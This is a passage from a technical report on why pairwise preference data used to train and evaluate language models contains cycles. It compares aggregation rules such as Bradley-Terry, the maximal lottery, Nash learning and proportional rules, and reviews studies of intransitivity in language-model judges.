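The table applies this formula to the 40-35-25 population, assuming that everyone votes against their own ranking 10 per cent of the time.

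| The person's votes | Group ABC | Group BCA | Group CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 58% | 6% | 36% |
| A over B, B over C | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 98% | 1% | 1% |

A person's group is uncertain after one vote but almost certain after three consistent votes. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) instead forms the clusters first and then fits a Bradley-Terry model to each. This method compared favourably with expectation-maximization in the paper's tests.

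### Choosing the number of groups

Adding a group never worsens the best possible fit to the votes used for training, so the analyst should choose the number of groups by how well the model predicts votes left out of training. She can use some of each person's votes to work out the person's group and then predict the rest. In the example with 10 per cent slips, a model with one group predicts 50 per cent of the left-out votes correctly. A model with two groups predicts 74 per cent if one group merges the BCA and CAB voters, and a model with three predicts 90 per cent. A fourth group can't help, because the remaining errors are slips.

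If two models predict about equally well, the one with fewer groups is usually safer, since each extra group adds as many numbers to estimate as there are options. Fitting the model to two random halves of the population provides another check, because groups that appear in only one half are probably accidental. Tastes may vary continuously, in which case the groups are only a convenient approximation. If each person votes only once, the model may find groups that don't exist, for the reasons given earlier.

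### What one score per option rewards

Sometimes everyone must share one answer, or the learner knows nothing about a new user. It then needs a rule for combining preferences, and fitting a single Bradley-Terry model amounts to choosing one. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \sum_j P(i \text{ over } j)$$

The left side is larger for options with higher scores, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as the win shares on the right. In the example, B wins 55 per cent of its comparisons on average, A wins 52.5 per cent and C wins 42.5 per cent. The fitted scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C.

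This is the same order that the Borda count gives. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards each option points for its position in each voter's ranking. It favours broadly acceptable options, and only 25 per cent of people rank B last, compared with 35 per cent for A and 40 per cent for C. B wins even though 65 per cent of people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues report a classic criticism that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones with both strong supporters and strong opponents.

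Liu and colleagues prove that scores can match a population's majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle, as is also true for one person's preferences. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three options at random, about 6 per cent of the populations had a majority cycle.

The standard Bradley-Terry fit can also go wrong when there is no cycle. In one of their examples, two people rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and three people rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the model puts X first because all five people prefer X to Y.

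Pairwise votes also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority a little and harms poorer students a lot. The paper proposes giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, so that a wide range can indicate disagreement. This method detected the conflict in a data set where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness.

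They also point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If a quarter of the ABC voters in the example claimed to rank the options ACB, B would lose enough votes for A to win. If more than half of them did so, C, the option they like least, would win.

### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

The Bradley-Terry result also depends on which pairs people compare. Without any B–C comparisons, the model fits the other two pairs exactly. It ranks C first, then A, then B, and predicts that 74 per cent of people would choose C over B, when only 25 per cent would. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses three groups with these same rankings to show that leaving out a different pair can put a different option first. A wins without A–C comparisons, and B wins without A–B comparisons.

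The winner can change even if every pair appears in the data. Suppose there are $w$ comparisons of B with C for every comparison on each of the other pairs:

| B–C comparisons per comparison on each other pair | First place |
|---|---|
| More than 3/4 | B |
| Between 1/3 and 3/4 | A |
| Fewer than 1/3 | C |

To find the upper boundary, suppose A and B have equal scores. The model then gives A 50 per cent against B, so it must give A 55 per cent against C to match A's actual total of 105. B has the same score, so the model also gives B 55 per cent against C. B's predicted and actual wins are equal when $0.5 + 0.55w = 0.35 + 0.75w$, which gives $w = 3/4$. The same calculation for A and C gives 1/3.

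Near-copies of an option can also change the result. If the data include a second version of B that is equally popular, A moves into first place because it beats two options instead of one. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The correction depends on how the analyst measures similarity.

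Some developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting a model. In the example, A, B and C would then each win one pair and lose one, so all three would have equal scores.

Ma and colleagues try to correct for uneven sampling when they compare AI systems in different contexts, such as different tasks or user groups. Their method estimates how likely people were to see each set of systems and uses that estimate to reduce bias in the estimated preferences. It can't recover a preference between two systems that people never compared.

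### The maximal lottery and Nash learning

Another approach is to choose an option at random, with probabilities that no alternative can beat by a majority on average. Such a set of probabilities is called a maximal lottery. The calculation uses the majority margins, which are 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. If the lottery picks the options with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, it must tie with each option:

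$$\begin{aligned} \text{against A:}\quad & 0.20\,p_C = 0.30\,p_B \\ \text{against B:}\quad & 0.30\,p_A = 0.50\,p_C \\ \text{against C:}\quad & 0.50\,p_B = 0.20\,p_A \end{aligned}$$

The solution is a lottery that picks A with a probability of 50 per cent, B with 20 per cent and C with 30 per cent. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Unlike the Bradley-Terry ranking, the lottery doesn't depend on how often people compare each pair, as long as there are enough votes to estimate every margin.

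Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Two models compete to produce the answer that people are more likely to prefer, and training aims for an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing its answers. For a fixed set of answers, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. In practice, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. In a simulation with colours as options, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that standard reward-based training instead settled on a single arbitrary colour.

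The maximal lottery also limits how badly people can fare when their strength of preference can't be observed. Halpern and colleagues divide the highest possible average satisfaction by the average each rule achieves, then compare the rules' worst cases. If people's choices respond strongly to differences in satisfaction, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as high for the Bradley-Terry winner as for the maximal lottery. No rule that sees only one anonymous comparison per person can do substantially better than the lottery in the worst case.

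However, the lottery does not give each group its share, because with two options and a 51 to 49 split it always picks the majority's choice. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a Nash solution mixes several answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that beats each of the others by majority. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but when there is a Condorcet winner, the solution always picks it, even if a minority prefers another answer.

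The probabilities can also respond oddly to changes of opinion. If 5 per cent of the population switched from BCA to ABC, they would move A from last place to first and C from second to last. Yet A's probability would stay at 50 per cent, and C's would rise from 30 to 40 per cent.

### Giving each group its share

A proportional rule chooses each option as often as people rank it first, so here it chooses A 40 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and C 25 per cent. A learner with full rankings can do this easily by picking a person at random and choosing that person's favourite. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, developed a rule that approximates these proportions using only a majority table.

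People who rank A first vote for it in every pair, so their share can't exceed A's lowest result, which is 40 per cent against C. The limits for B and C are 35 and 25 per cent. These three limits add up to 100 per cent, so each must equal the true share. Usually the limits add up to more than 100 per cent, and the rule then divides each one by their total.

The result can then be far from proportional. If half the population ranks the options ABC and half ranks them CBA, every limit is 50 per cent and each option gets a third, although nobody ranks B first. Kim and colleagues prove that with $M$ options, no rule based on pairwise votes can guarantee every option more than $2/M$ of its proportional share, which is a tenth when there are 20 options.

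A proportional rule must also sometimes choose options that would lose a majority vote to another option. Kim and colleagues therefore added a setting that shifts probability towards options with higher limits. At the setting's extreme, the rule always picks the option with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

The rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens. The win rate is the chance that someone prefers the recommended film to a random one. The proportionality level is the smallest ratio, across the films, between the probability that the rule recommends a film and the share of people who rank that film first.

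| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The proportional rule gave every film at least 49 per cent of its proportional share, but its win rate was 18 percentage points below that of Bradley-Terry scores. An intermediate setting was also harder to manipulate. Under that setting, a group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 points under Bradley-Terry scores and 1.2 under Nash learning.

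The results for language models were weaker. When simulated people chose between ten colours, the proportional rule reached a level of only 0.09 and a win rate of 62 per cent against the original model, compared with zero and 86 per cent for DPO. When groups preferred different writing styles, the rule raised the level from 0.38 to 0.50 with almost no loss in win rate. When groups wanted different degrees of expertise, it raised the level from 0.13 to 0.14. In the style and expertise tests, a language model supplied the preferences and classified the trained model's answers, which made the measurements noisy.

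### Offering a first answer and then alternatives

Pásztor and colleagues developed Stackelberg learning, in which a Leader answers first and a Follower sees that answer and tries to produce one that people prefer. The Leader therefore picks the answer that does best in its worst comparison. In the example this is A, whose worst result is 40 per cent against C, while B's is 35 per cent against A and C's is 25 per cent against B. The proportional rule makes the same choice at its extreme setting.

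If a user rejects A, the Follower offers C. If the user also rejects C, it offers B, so everyone sees their favourite within three answers. Three independent draws from the maximal lottery would include a randomly chosen user's favourite only 68 per cent of the time. But this advantage comes largely from not repeating answers, and a lottery that excluded rejected options would also offer all three.

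Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model this way and judged the answers with a preference model based on human ratings of five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. The Leader and a model trained by Nash learning were almost exactly tied. The Follower's answers beat the Nash model's 59 per cent of the time and the Leader's 61 per cent of the time. When the Nash model revised its own answers, the new versions were better only 49 per cent of the time, so a second attempt without specific training was not enough to improve them.

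In a test with a larger model, the Follower scored 45 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark meant to approximate human preferences, compared with 35 per cent for the Leader and 9 per cent for the original model. But its accuracy on checkable instructions was 62 per cent, below the Leader's 72 per cent and the original model's 67 per cent. These experiments show that the Follower can improve answers as measured by a shared standard, but they did not test whether people with different tastes found their favourites sooner.

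### Whether answers should be random

The next table compares the rules on the 40-35-25 population. The third column gives the share of people who would prefer the rule's answer to the strongest alternative. The last column gives the chance that a random user gets her favourite on the first attempt.

| Rule | Answer | Against the strongest alternative | Favourite on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
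| Bradley-Terry, equal votes | always B | 35% | 35% |
| Stackelberg Leader | always A | 40% | 40% |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% | 34.5% |
| Proportional rule | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | 47% | 34.5% |

Always answering A satisfies more people on the first attempt than either lottery does. The case for a lottery is that without one, the other 60 per cent of users would never get their favourite, however often they asked. A lottery that shares out the answers can also avoid sudden reversals. Kim and colleagues note that when two options are nearly tied, a tiny change in opinion can switch both Bradley-Terry scoring and Nash learning from always choosing one to always choosing the other. The proportional rule's probabilities would barely change.

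Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where people need consistency and reliability. A system could partly meet this objection by drawing once for each user and giving that user the same answer every time. Different users would still get different answers, which is acceptable for a film recommendation but not for a medical dose. Drawing at random makes sense only when people disagree about what they want. If they disagree about a fact, the system should try to find out who is right.

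### Whether to personalise

In the example, a system that knew each user's ranking could give everyone their favourite without a lottery. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold, and they note calls to limit it. One such limit would let users choose the length, tone or level of detail of an answer while keeping its factual content the same for everyone. The system could also let users see and change what it has inferred about them.

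This boundary is hard to draw when people need different information. A student from a poor family needs to hear about the Pell Grant, while a richer one may not. Leaving it out for users who seem well-off would save them little time and could do serious harm if the system had guessed wrong. It is safer to give this kind of information to everyone.

Personalisation also can't settle decisions that everyone shares, such as the wording of a public notice, so these still need a rule for combining preferences. For private choices, a system can avoid much of the guesswork by asking users what they prefer. In the 40-35-25 population, a new user who sees A, B and C together and picks a favourite reveals her whole ranking.

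## What the wrong correction does, and how to treat data with several sources

Each correction works only if the analyst is right about the cycle's source. The table shows the result of applying each correction to each source. A flexible comparison rule here means any model of choice that allows cycles, such as a threshold rule or scores with a cyclic part.

| Source of the cycle | Average or filter the votes | Fit a flexible comparison rule | Fit groups of people |
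|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Recovers the true ranking | Learns a rule nobody uses | Invents groups |
| One person's threshold rule | Makes the cycle firmer or deletes correct votes | Predicts the person's choices | Splits one person into several |
| Coherent people who differ | Overrides people who made no mistake | Describes none of them | Predicts each group's choices |

### Treating real preferences as errors

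Averaging the employer's votes removes his slips but leaves his threshold rule, so the cycle becomes clearer with every extra vote. Filtering is no better, because all three votes in his usual cycle are correct and a filter that breaks the cycle has to delete one of them.

When Bower and Balzano simulated people who compared options only on the attributes that differed most, the error of a one-score model did not shrink as the number of comparisons grew. Such a model can also greatly understate uncertainty. In simulations for *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, with cyclic data on ten options, the Bradley-Terry model's 95 per cent intervals for the log-odds of each pair contained the true value only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a model with a cyclic part.

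With a mixed population, the same correction overrides preferences that people actually hold. In the nine-vote example, an analyst can break the cycle by dropping C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. But two of the three voters prefer C to A, and neither made a mistake. Dropping A over B or B over C instead would also override two voters.

Weighting voters by reliability makes this worse. Once the analyst has settled on the ranking A, B, C, the voter who ranks them B, C, A disagrees on two of the three pairs, so her error rate appears to be two-thirds. At that error rate, the formula for weighting annotators halves the odds that the option she votes for is better, so her vote for C over A counts as evidence for A.

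*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that treating disagreement as noise assumes that each item has a single correct label. This assumption affects which data are kept. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15 per cent of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better answer. Its annotators had a written criterion for each comparison, which leaves less room for taste. Without such criteria, the same filter could remove the samples that show people want different things.

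A few votes per item aren't enough to tell real disagreement from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may mean that the annotators have different standards for hate speech, or that one of them misread the post.

### Fitting rules or groups to noise

Suppose a judge ranks A above B and B above C, and each choice she makes between two options matches that ranking 70 per cent of the time. If she judges each pair once, there is a 15 per cent chance that she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If the options trade one attribute against another, as the employer's applicants do, a threshold rule can fit those three choices perfectly. It will then predict that she chooses C over A next time, which she does only 30 per cent of the time.

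A model flexible enough to match one vote on every pair will correctly predict 58 per cent of this judge's next votes, while her true ranking would predict 70 per cent. Such a model can fit even more noise when there are more options, so Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of three-option cycles that explains the data. Without that restriction, many different sets would explain the data, because a model can also represent a cycle among B, C and D as a combination of cycles in ABC, ACD and ABD.

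Fitting a group model to the same noise can make people who share one taste look as if they have several. Suppose 100 judges all have the ranking ABC, and each choice they make matches it 70 per cent of the time. After one vote on each pair, about 34 judges will have given answers that fit ABC, another 45 will fit one of the other five rankings, and 21 will have produced a cycle. An analyst who sorts them by these answers will find six apparent tastes. But if the judges she puts under BAC compare A and B again, each has only a 30 per cent chance of choosing B, like everyone else.

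A better fit is not evidence that the extra groups exist. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, infer groups from a pooled table alone. In one test they generated 1,000 rankings of 12 options from two equal groups, with some variation within each. When they allowed two groups, their method recovered the two halves exactly. When they allowed four, it produced groups of 39.7, 39.4, 10.6 and 10.3 per cent, and the fit to the table rose from 95.7 to 98.3 per cent. They suggest looking for the point where adding a group barely improves the fit, though noise makes that point harder to identify.

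A clustering method can find the correct number of groups and still put some people in the wrong one. This happened in the simulations in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026), mainly because those people had given too few preferences.

### Mistaking one person for several, or several for one

In the nine-vote table, the employer's votes match those of three equal groups with different rankings, so an analyst who fits a group model without knowing that the votes came from one person can wrongly infer three groups with different tastes. If he slips only 10 per cent of the time, his shares rise to 90 per cent and no mixture of rankings can match them. The best-fitting mixture predicts that he will choose C over A 67 per cent of the time, instead of 90.

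Chawla and colleagues fitted a group model to the repeated choices of individual language models. They often found several orderings, even for questions with only one correct ranking, such as which of two cities has more people. They attribute the extra orderings on factual questions to persistent confusion about particular items. They did not test whether comparison on several attributes could explain the cycles instead.

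Fitting a threshold rule to a mixed population has the opposite effect. For the three voters, the rule predicts A over B, B over C and C over A. These predictions match two-thirds of the votes, but each voter disagrees with one prediction, so the rule doesn't describe any of the voters.

Psychologists run this risk too. Regenwetter (2008), in *Behavioural social choice*, observes that research on individual decisions routinely pools data across people. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* warns that when data are pooled, people who all follow one theory can look as if they follow a competing one. Researchers can't detect or fix this problem with larger samples or replications, because the pooled pattern is real and will appear again.

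### The order of correction

Real data can contain all three sources at once. The analyst should then work outwards from the individual:

1. Measure each person's error rate from repeated votes, some of them on different days.
2. Model each person's choices, starting with a ranking. Add a threshold or a cyclic part only if the same cycle returns more often than error or a changing ranking can explain.
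3. Combine people, either by grouping those with similar preferences or by applying an openly stated rule.

The analyst should estimate error first, because the later steps depend on how many cycles to expect from one person and how much disagreement to expect between people who want the same thing. She should measure it by whether people repeat their answers. If she measures it by whether they avoid cycles, she will discard threshold users as careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding data mainly when the problems are confined to identifiable annotators or items, since broader filters may remove valid answers along with noise.

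In *A layered analysis of probabilistic preferential choice across social distances*, Cavagnaro, Yang and Regenwetter show how to start simply when modelling individuals. Their participants chose between lotteries for themselves, a friend and a stranger. The researchers analysed each person's choices separately. They first asked the broadest question, whether the choices were consistent with transitive preferences, and then tested finer properties.

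The combined result can include a threshold user even if she has no ranking. A majority table or a maximal lottery uses only her preference on each pair. For a proportional rule, the analyst can ask her to pick a favourite from the full set. Combining people's preferences instead of their raw votes also prevents someone who answered 100 questions from counting ten times as much as someone who answered ten.

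Reversing the order destroys information, because a pooled table contains only sums, and many different sets of people could produce the same sums. Filtering too early also loses information. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, suggest that others could use their filtered comparisons to train models that allow cycles, but their automatic filter would already have removed the cycles such a model needs to learn from.

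The analyst can still estimate everything in one model as long as she keeps each person's votes separate. This helps when people have answered few questions. Tsai and Böckenholt (2008), in *On the importance of distinguishing between within- and between-subject effects*, developed a model in which a judge's value for an option can change systematically between comparisons and judges can differ from each other. The model captured both systematic violations of transitivity and differences in taste when applied to choices between rewards at different times.

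*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to separate noisy labels from lasting disagreements between groups. On synthetic data with such disagreements, it recovered the true labels better than traditional methods. With real annotators, it would help only if the recorded backgrounds matched the groups that actually disagree.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose Ruth follows a threshold rule and sometimes makes mistakes, Sam ranks the options A, B, C, and Tom ranks them C, B, A. Each judges every pair ten times over several days.

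| Comparison | Ruth | Sam | Tom | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 19 of 30 |
| B over C | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 19 of 30 |
| C over A | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19 of 30 |

An analyst who has only the last column sees a cycle with a 63 per cent majority on every pair. If she blames random error and picks the best-fitting ranking, she has to count 41 of the 90 votes as mistakes, although only three are. If she fits a flexible rule, it predicts Ruth's choices well but is wrong about one of Sam's preferences and two of Tom's.

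A group model does no better with this column. The shares add up to 1.9, so a mixture of rankings can reproduce them, but every such mixture assigns more than half of the population to the rankings BCA and CAB, which nobody holds. It also assigns at most 10 per cent to Tom's ranking, although he is a third of the group.

Considered individually, Sam and Tom never reverse an answer. Any two of Ruth's answers about the same pair differ 20 per cent of the time, which implies an error rate of about 11 per cent. If she had a fixed ranking, she would have to be indifferent on at least one of these pairs or prefer the option she usually rejected. Even if she were indifferent, the chance of her rejecting that option at least nine times out of ten would be only about 1 per cent. A changing ranking is also unlikely, since her shares add up to 2.7, well above the limit of 2.

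The analyst therefore models Ruth as following a cyclic rule with occasional slips, and Sam and Tom as each following their own ranking. This model matches 87 of the 90 votes, compared with 57 for the pooled majorities and 49 for the best single ranking.

The analyst combines them only after that. Sam and Tom disagree on every pair, so Ruth decides every majority. The analyst can show Ruth her cycle and ask whether she wants to change it. If Ruth settles on a ranking, the group will have that ranking too. If she keeps the cycle, the group needs a rule such as the maximal lottery, which here gives each option a one-third chance. The pooled table would not have shown that the group's cycle depended on one person.

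### When only anonymous votes exist

If nobody recorded who cast each vote, the analyst should report the range of explanations that fit. For a two-to-one split on a pair, the formulas of Saravanan and colleagues allow a stable component anywhere from 0 to 0.89, and up to two-thirds of the answers may come from voters who consider the options tied. If all three pairs in a cycle split two to one, anywhere from none to all of the people could have cyclic preferences. The votes could come from three groups with coherent preferences, or from a population in which two-thirds of people have the cyclic preference and one-third have its reverse.

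Some decisions are reasonable whatever causes the cycle. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, but each beats a fourth option, D, with 95 per cent of the votes. If the voters are noisy judges, dropping D is sensible because it is almost certainly the worst option. If they follow a threshold rule, it is sensible because they prefer each of the others to D. If they are coherent people who differ, at most 5 per cent can have D as their favourite, so dropping it disappoints few of them.

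For A, B and C, the safest course is to let each user choose from all three. A nearly indifferent person loses little whichever they pick, a threshold user can weigh the whole set, and people with different rankings can each take their favourite. If everyone must have the same option, the votes give no strong reason to prefer one, so the choice can be based on cost or ease of reversal.

The *Covariate-Assisted* model's grouped rankings follow the same principle by ordering options only where the evidence supports it. In an analysis of 503 contests among nine guanacos, the estimated probability that the animals had any consistent ranking was only 63 per cent. The one adult male still ranked last at every standard of evidence considered, but finer distinctions among most of the females had little support.

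When the explanations lead to different decisions, the analyst needs new votes. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that chose whether to average, personalise or ask again did little better than chance when it had only anonymous votes. It worked reliably only with both repeated votes and a "no preference" option.

The new votes should cover whole triples so that they can be used to detect threshold users as well. The six-vote design described earlier takes 300 votes for 50 people and one triple. If the budget covers only a few triples, they should be ones that affect the decision, such as those among the leading options.

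## Finding the source of cycles in language models' judgements

New votes are easy to collect from a language model, because it can answer the same question hundreds of times without seeing its earlier answers if each question starts a new conversation. Language models also supply many of the comparisons that learners now train on. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses one in place of human annotators to produce preference data. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses one to compare every pair of answers that a model in training gives to a prompt, and rewards each answer with its average margin over the others. If three answers form a cycle with equal margins, their comparisons with each other add nothing to any answer's reward.

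Some analysts set a model to give its most probable answer every time. Repeating a question then doesn't measure error, because the model repeats its mistakes too. These analysts need to vary the order and wording of the question, or read the probability of each answer directly from the model, as Wasson and colleagues did.

### How often language-model judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare other language models' answers to the same instructions. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the judge's probabilities, and treated an average between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent as a tie. Their count of non-transitive cases includes inconsistent ties, as when a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. The table gives the range across four sets of three models.

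| Judge | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.25% to 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks far less consistent only when ties are counted. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its three preferences, so its average preference across the two orders was often close to 50 per cent, which is a tie.

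Position bias can produce a cycle even if the judge has a single ranking. Suppose a judge's Bradley-Terry scores put C ahead of B by 2 and B ahead of A by 2, but the option shown first gets a bonus of 3. If the options in each pair are always shown in alphabetical order, the judge chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time. Averaging the results from both orders restores the ranking. C then beats B 63 per cent of the time, B beats A equally often, and C beats A 87 per cent of the time.

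Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions to compare 20 models. They found no cycles among the models when they used both orders, but at least one when they picked an order at random for each comparison.

They argue that position bias is not the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes non-transitive even when order made no difference. The evidence is thin. When the judge compared three models of similar quality, its preferences didn't depend on order for 217 instructions, and were non-transitive for only one of these, compared with 67 of the other 588. Reducing position bias also doesn't necessarily reduce cycles. Asking the judge to reason first raised the number of order-independent instructions to 301, but it raised the number of non-transitive cases without ties from 23 to 47.

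Newer measurements vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a data set of preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. It treats some triples as untestable, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found rates of 0.8 to 4.1 per cent when four models judged summaries. The median document had no violations, and most violations came from a few documents whose summaries differed only subtly in quality. Random error would produce the same concentration among close options.

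More capable models tend to have fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* found this across 20 models, of which GPT-5.4 was the most capable, when they chose between tasks they then had to perform. In *Who can we trust?* (2026), judges with more cycles also had lower reliability estimates in a statistical model.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small models decide who should get priority for housing or emergency care. The share of intransitive triples stayed about the same as they included more people. They formed the smaller sets by sampling people at random from the larger ones, so every triple was equally likely to be included and the expected share stays constant whatever causes the cycles. They contrast their result with a Bradley-Terry judge whose options have equally spaced scores, for whom the share falls towards zero as added options widen the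 range of scores. Because of how they sampled, this contrast is not evidence against random error.

The study also shows why the cycle rate alone is not enough to choose a judge. The Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four data sets, but the Qwen model's rankings agreed most closely with each other when the researchers repeated the procedure with different pairs.

Few experiments have used options designed to expose a threshold rule. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on sets of gambles from human experiments, including Tversky's. It found only 11 substantial violations of weak stochastic transitivity or the mixture-of-rankings model, all in versions tuned for conversation or instructions. But the models read the chances of winning as numbers, a format in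 which people rarely have cycles either, so the result provides little evidence about attributes that a model can judge only roughly.

### A test against a single noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's cycles come from several coherent rankings within the model. They tested seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, on four questions:

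- Which of two jokes is funnier?
- Which of two people should a runaway car sacrifice?
- Which of two US cities has the larger population?
- Which of two isotopes has the longer half-life?

Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, using four wordings and both orders, and labelled the options with random letters.

Their test resembles the earlier simulations of a noisy judge, but allows errors to become rarer as the gap between items grows. It first calculates each item's average share of wins, then fits a curve that converts the difference between two items' averages into a chance of winning. The curve can have any shape, provided it never falls as the difference grows. Finally, the test simulates votes from the curve and checks whether the real votes violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones do.

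The size of a violation is how far the top option's share of wins over the bottom one falls below the minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires. The average violation was significantly larger in the real votes than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task. The difference remained when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

These violations can occur without a cycle. Suppose a model knows the populations of cities A and B well but has only a vague idea of C's. It might choose A over B 96 per cent of the time, B over C 80 per cent and A over C 86 per cent. These choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to choose A over C at least 96 per cent of the time, so the shortfall is 10 percentage points. Failing the test therefore rules out a single ranking only if all the items are equally noisy.

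Some of the violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the published tables don't give the share of triples whose majority choices form a cycle. Some of the shortfalls were tiny. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the typical excess over the simulations was 0.02 percentage points.

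The controls do not rule out other explanations. Analysing each order separately leaves position bias in place, so a judge with one ranking can still violate transitivity, as in the example with a bonus of 3. Pooling both orders balances a constant position bias, but the main analysis also pools four wordings, and different wordings might produce different rankings. A better control would average the two orders within each wording. The researchers describe a way to average the orders, but their table of controls covers only fixed orders.

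The random labels may not work as intended either. As written, the published algorithm draws two letters once for each pair and keeps them for every repetition. If a model favours some letters, that bias adds a lasting error to the pair, and neither more votes nor swapping the order removes it. Drawing new letters for every question would turn the bias into random noise.

### How many rankings the model estimates

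To estimate the number of rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model like those used for groups of people. For each answer, the language model is assumed to draw one of up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores. It then either follows those scores or, with some probability, tosses a coin. The chance of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k w_k \left[ \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(s_i^{(k)} - s_j^{(k)}\big) \right]$$

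Here $w_k$ is how often the model draws ranking $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a coin toss under that ranking, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The estimated number of rankings takes their weights into account, so two equally common rankings count as 2, while two with weights of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4.

| Judge | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
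| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. The human figure comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected many people's votes on such dilemmas, so it reflects variation between people as well as within each person. The most common human ranking, with a weight of 59 per cent, gives priority to saving children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 per cent, gives priority to saving doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first.

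Chawla and colleagues tested the method on simulated votes with one, two, three or five true rankings. They report good recovery for up to four rankings and worse recovery for five, although they did not simulate exactly four. In one example with five, the estimated scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, but the estimates for the less common rankings were much less accurate. Recovery also failed when coin tosses dominated. The fit allows at most five rankings, so the estimates of 4.9 are close to that maximum and are not reliable as exact counts.

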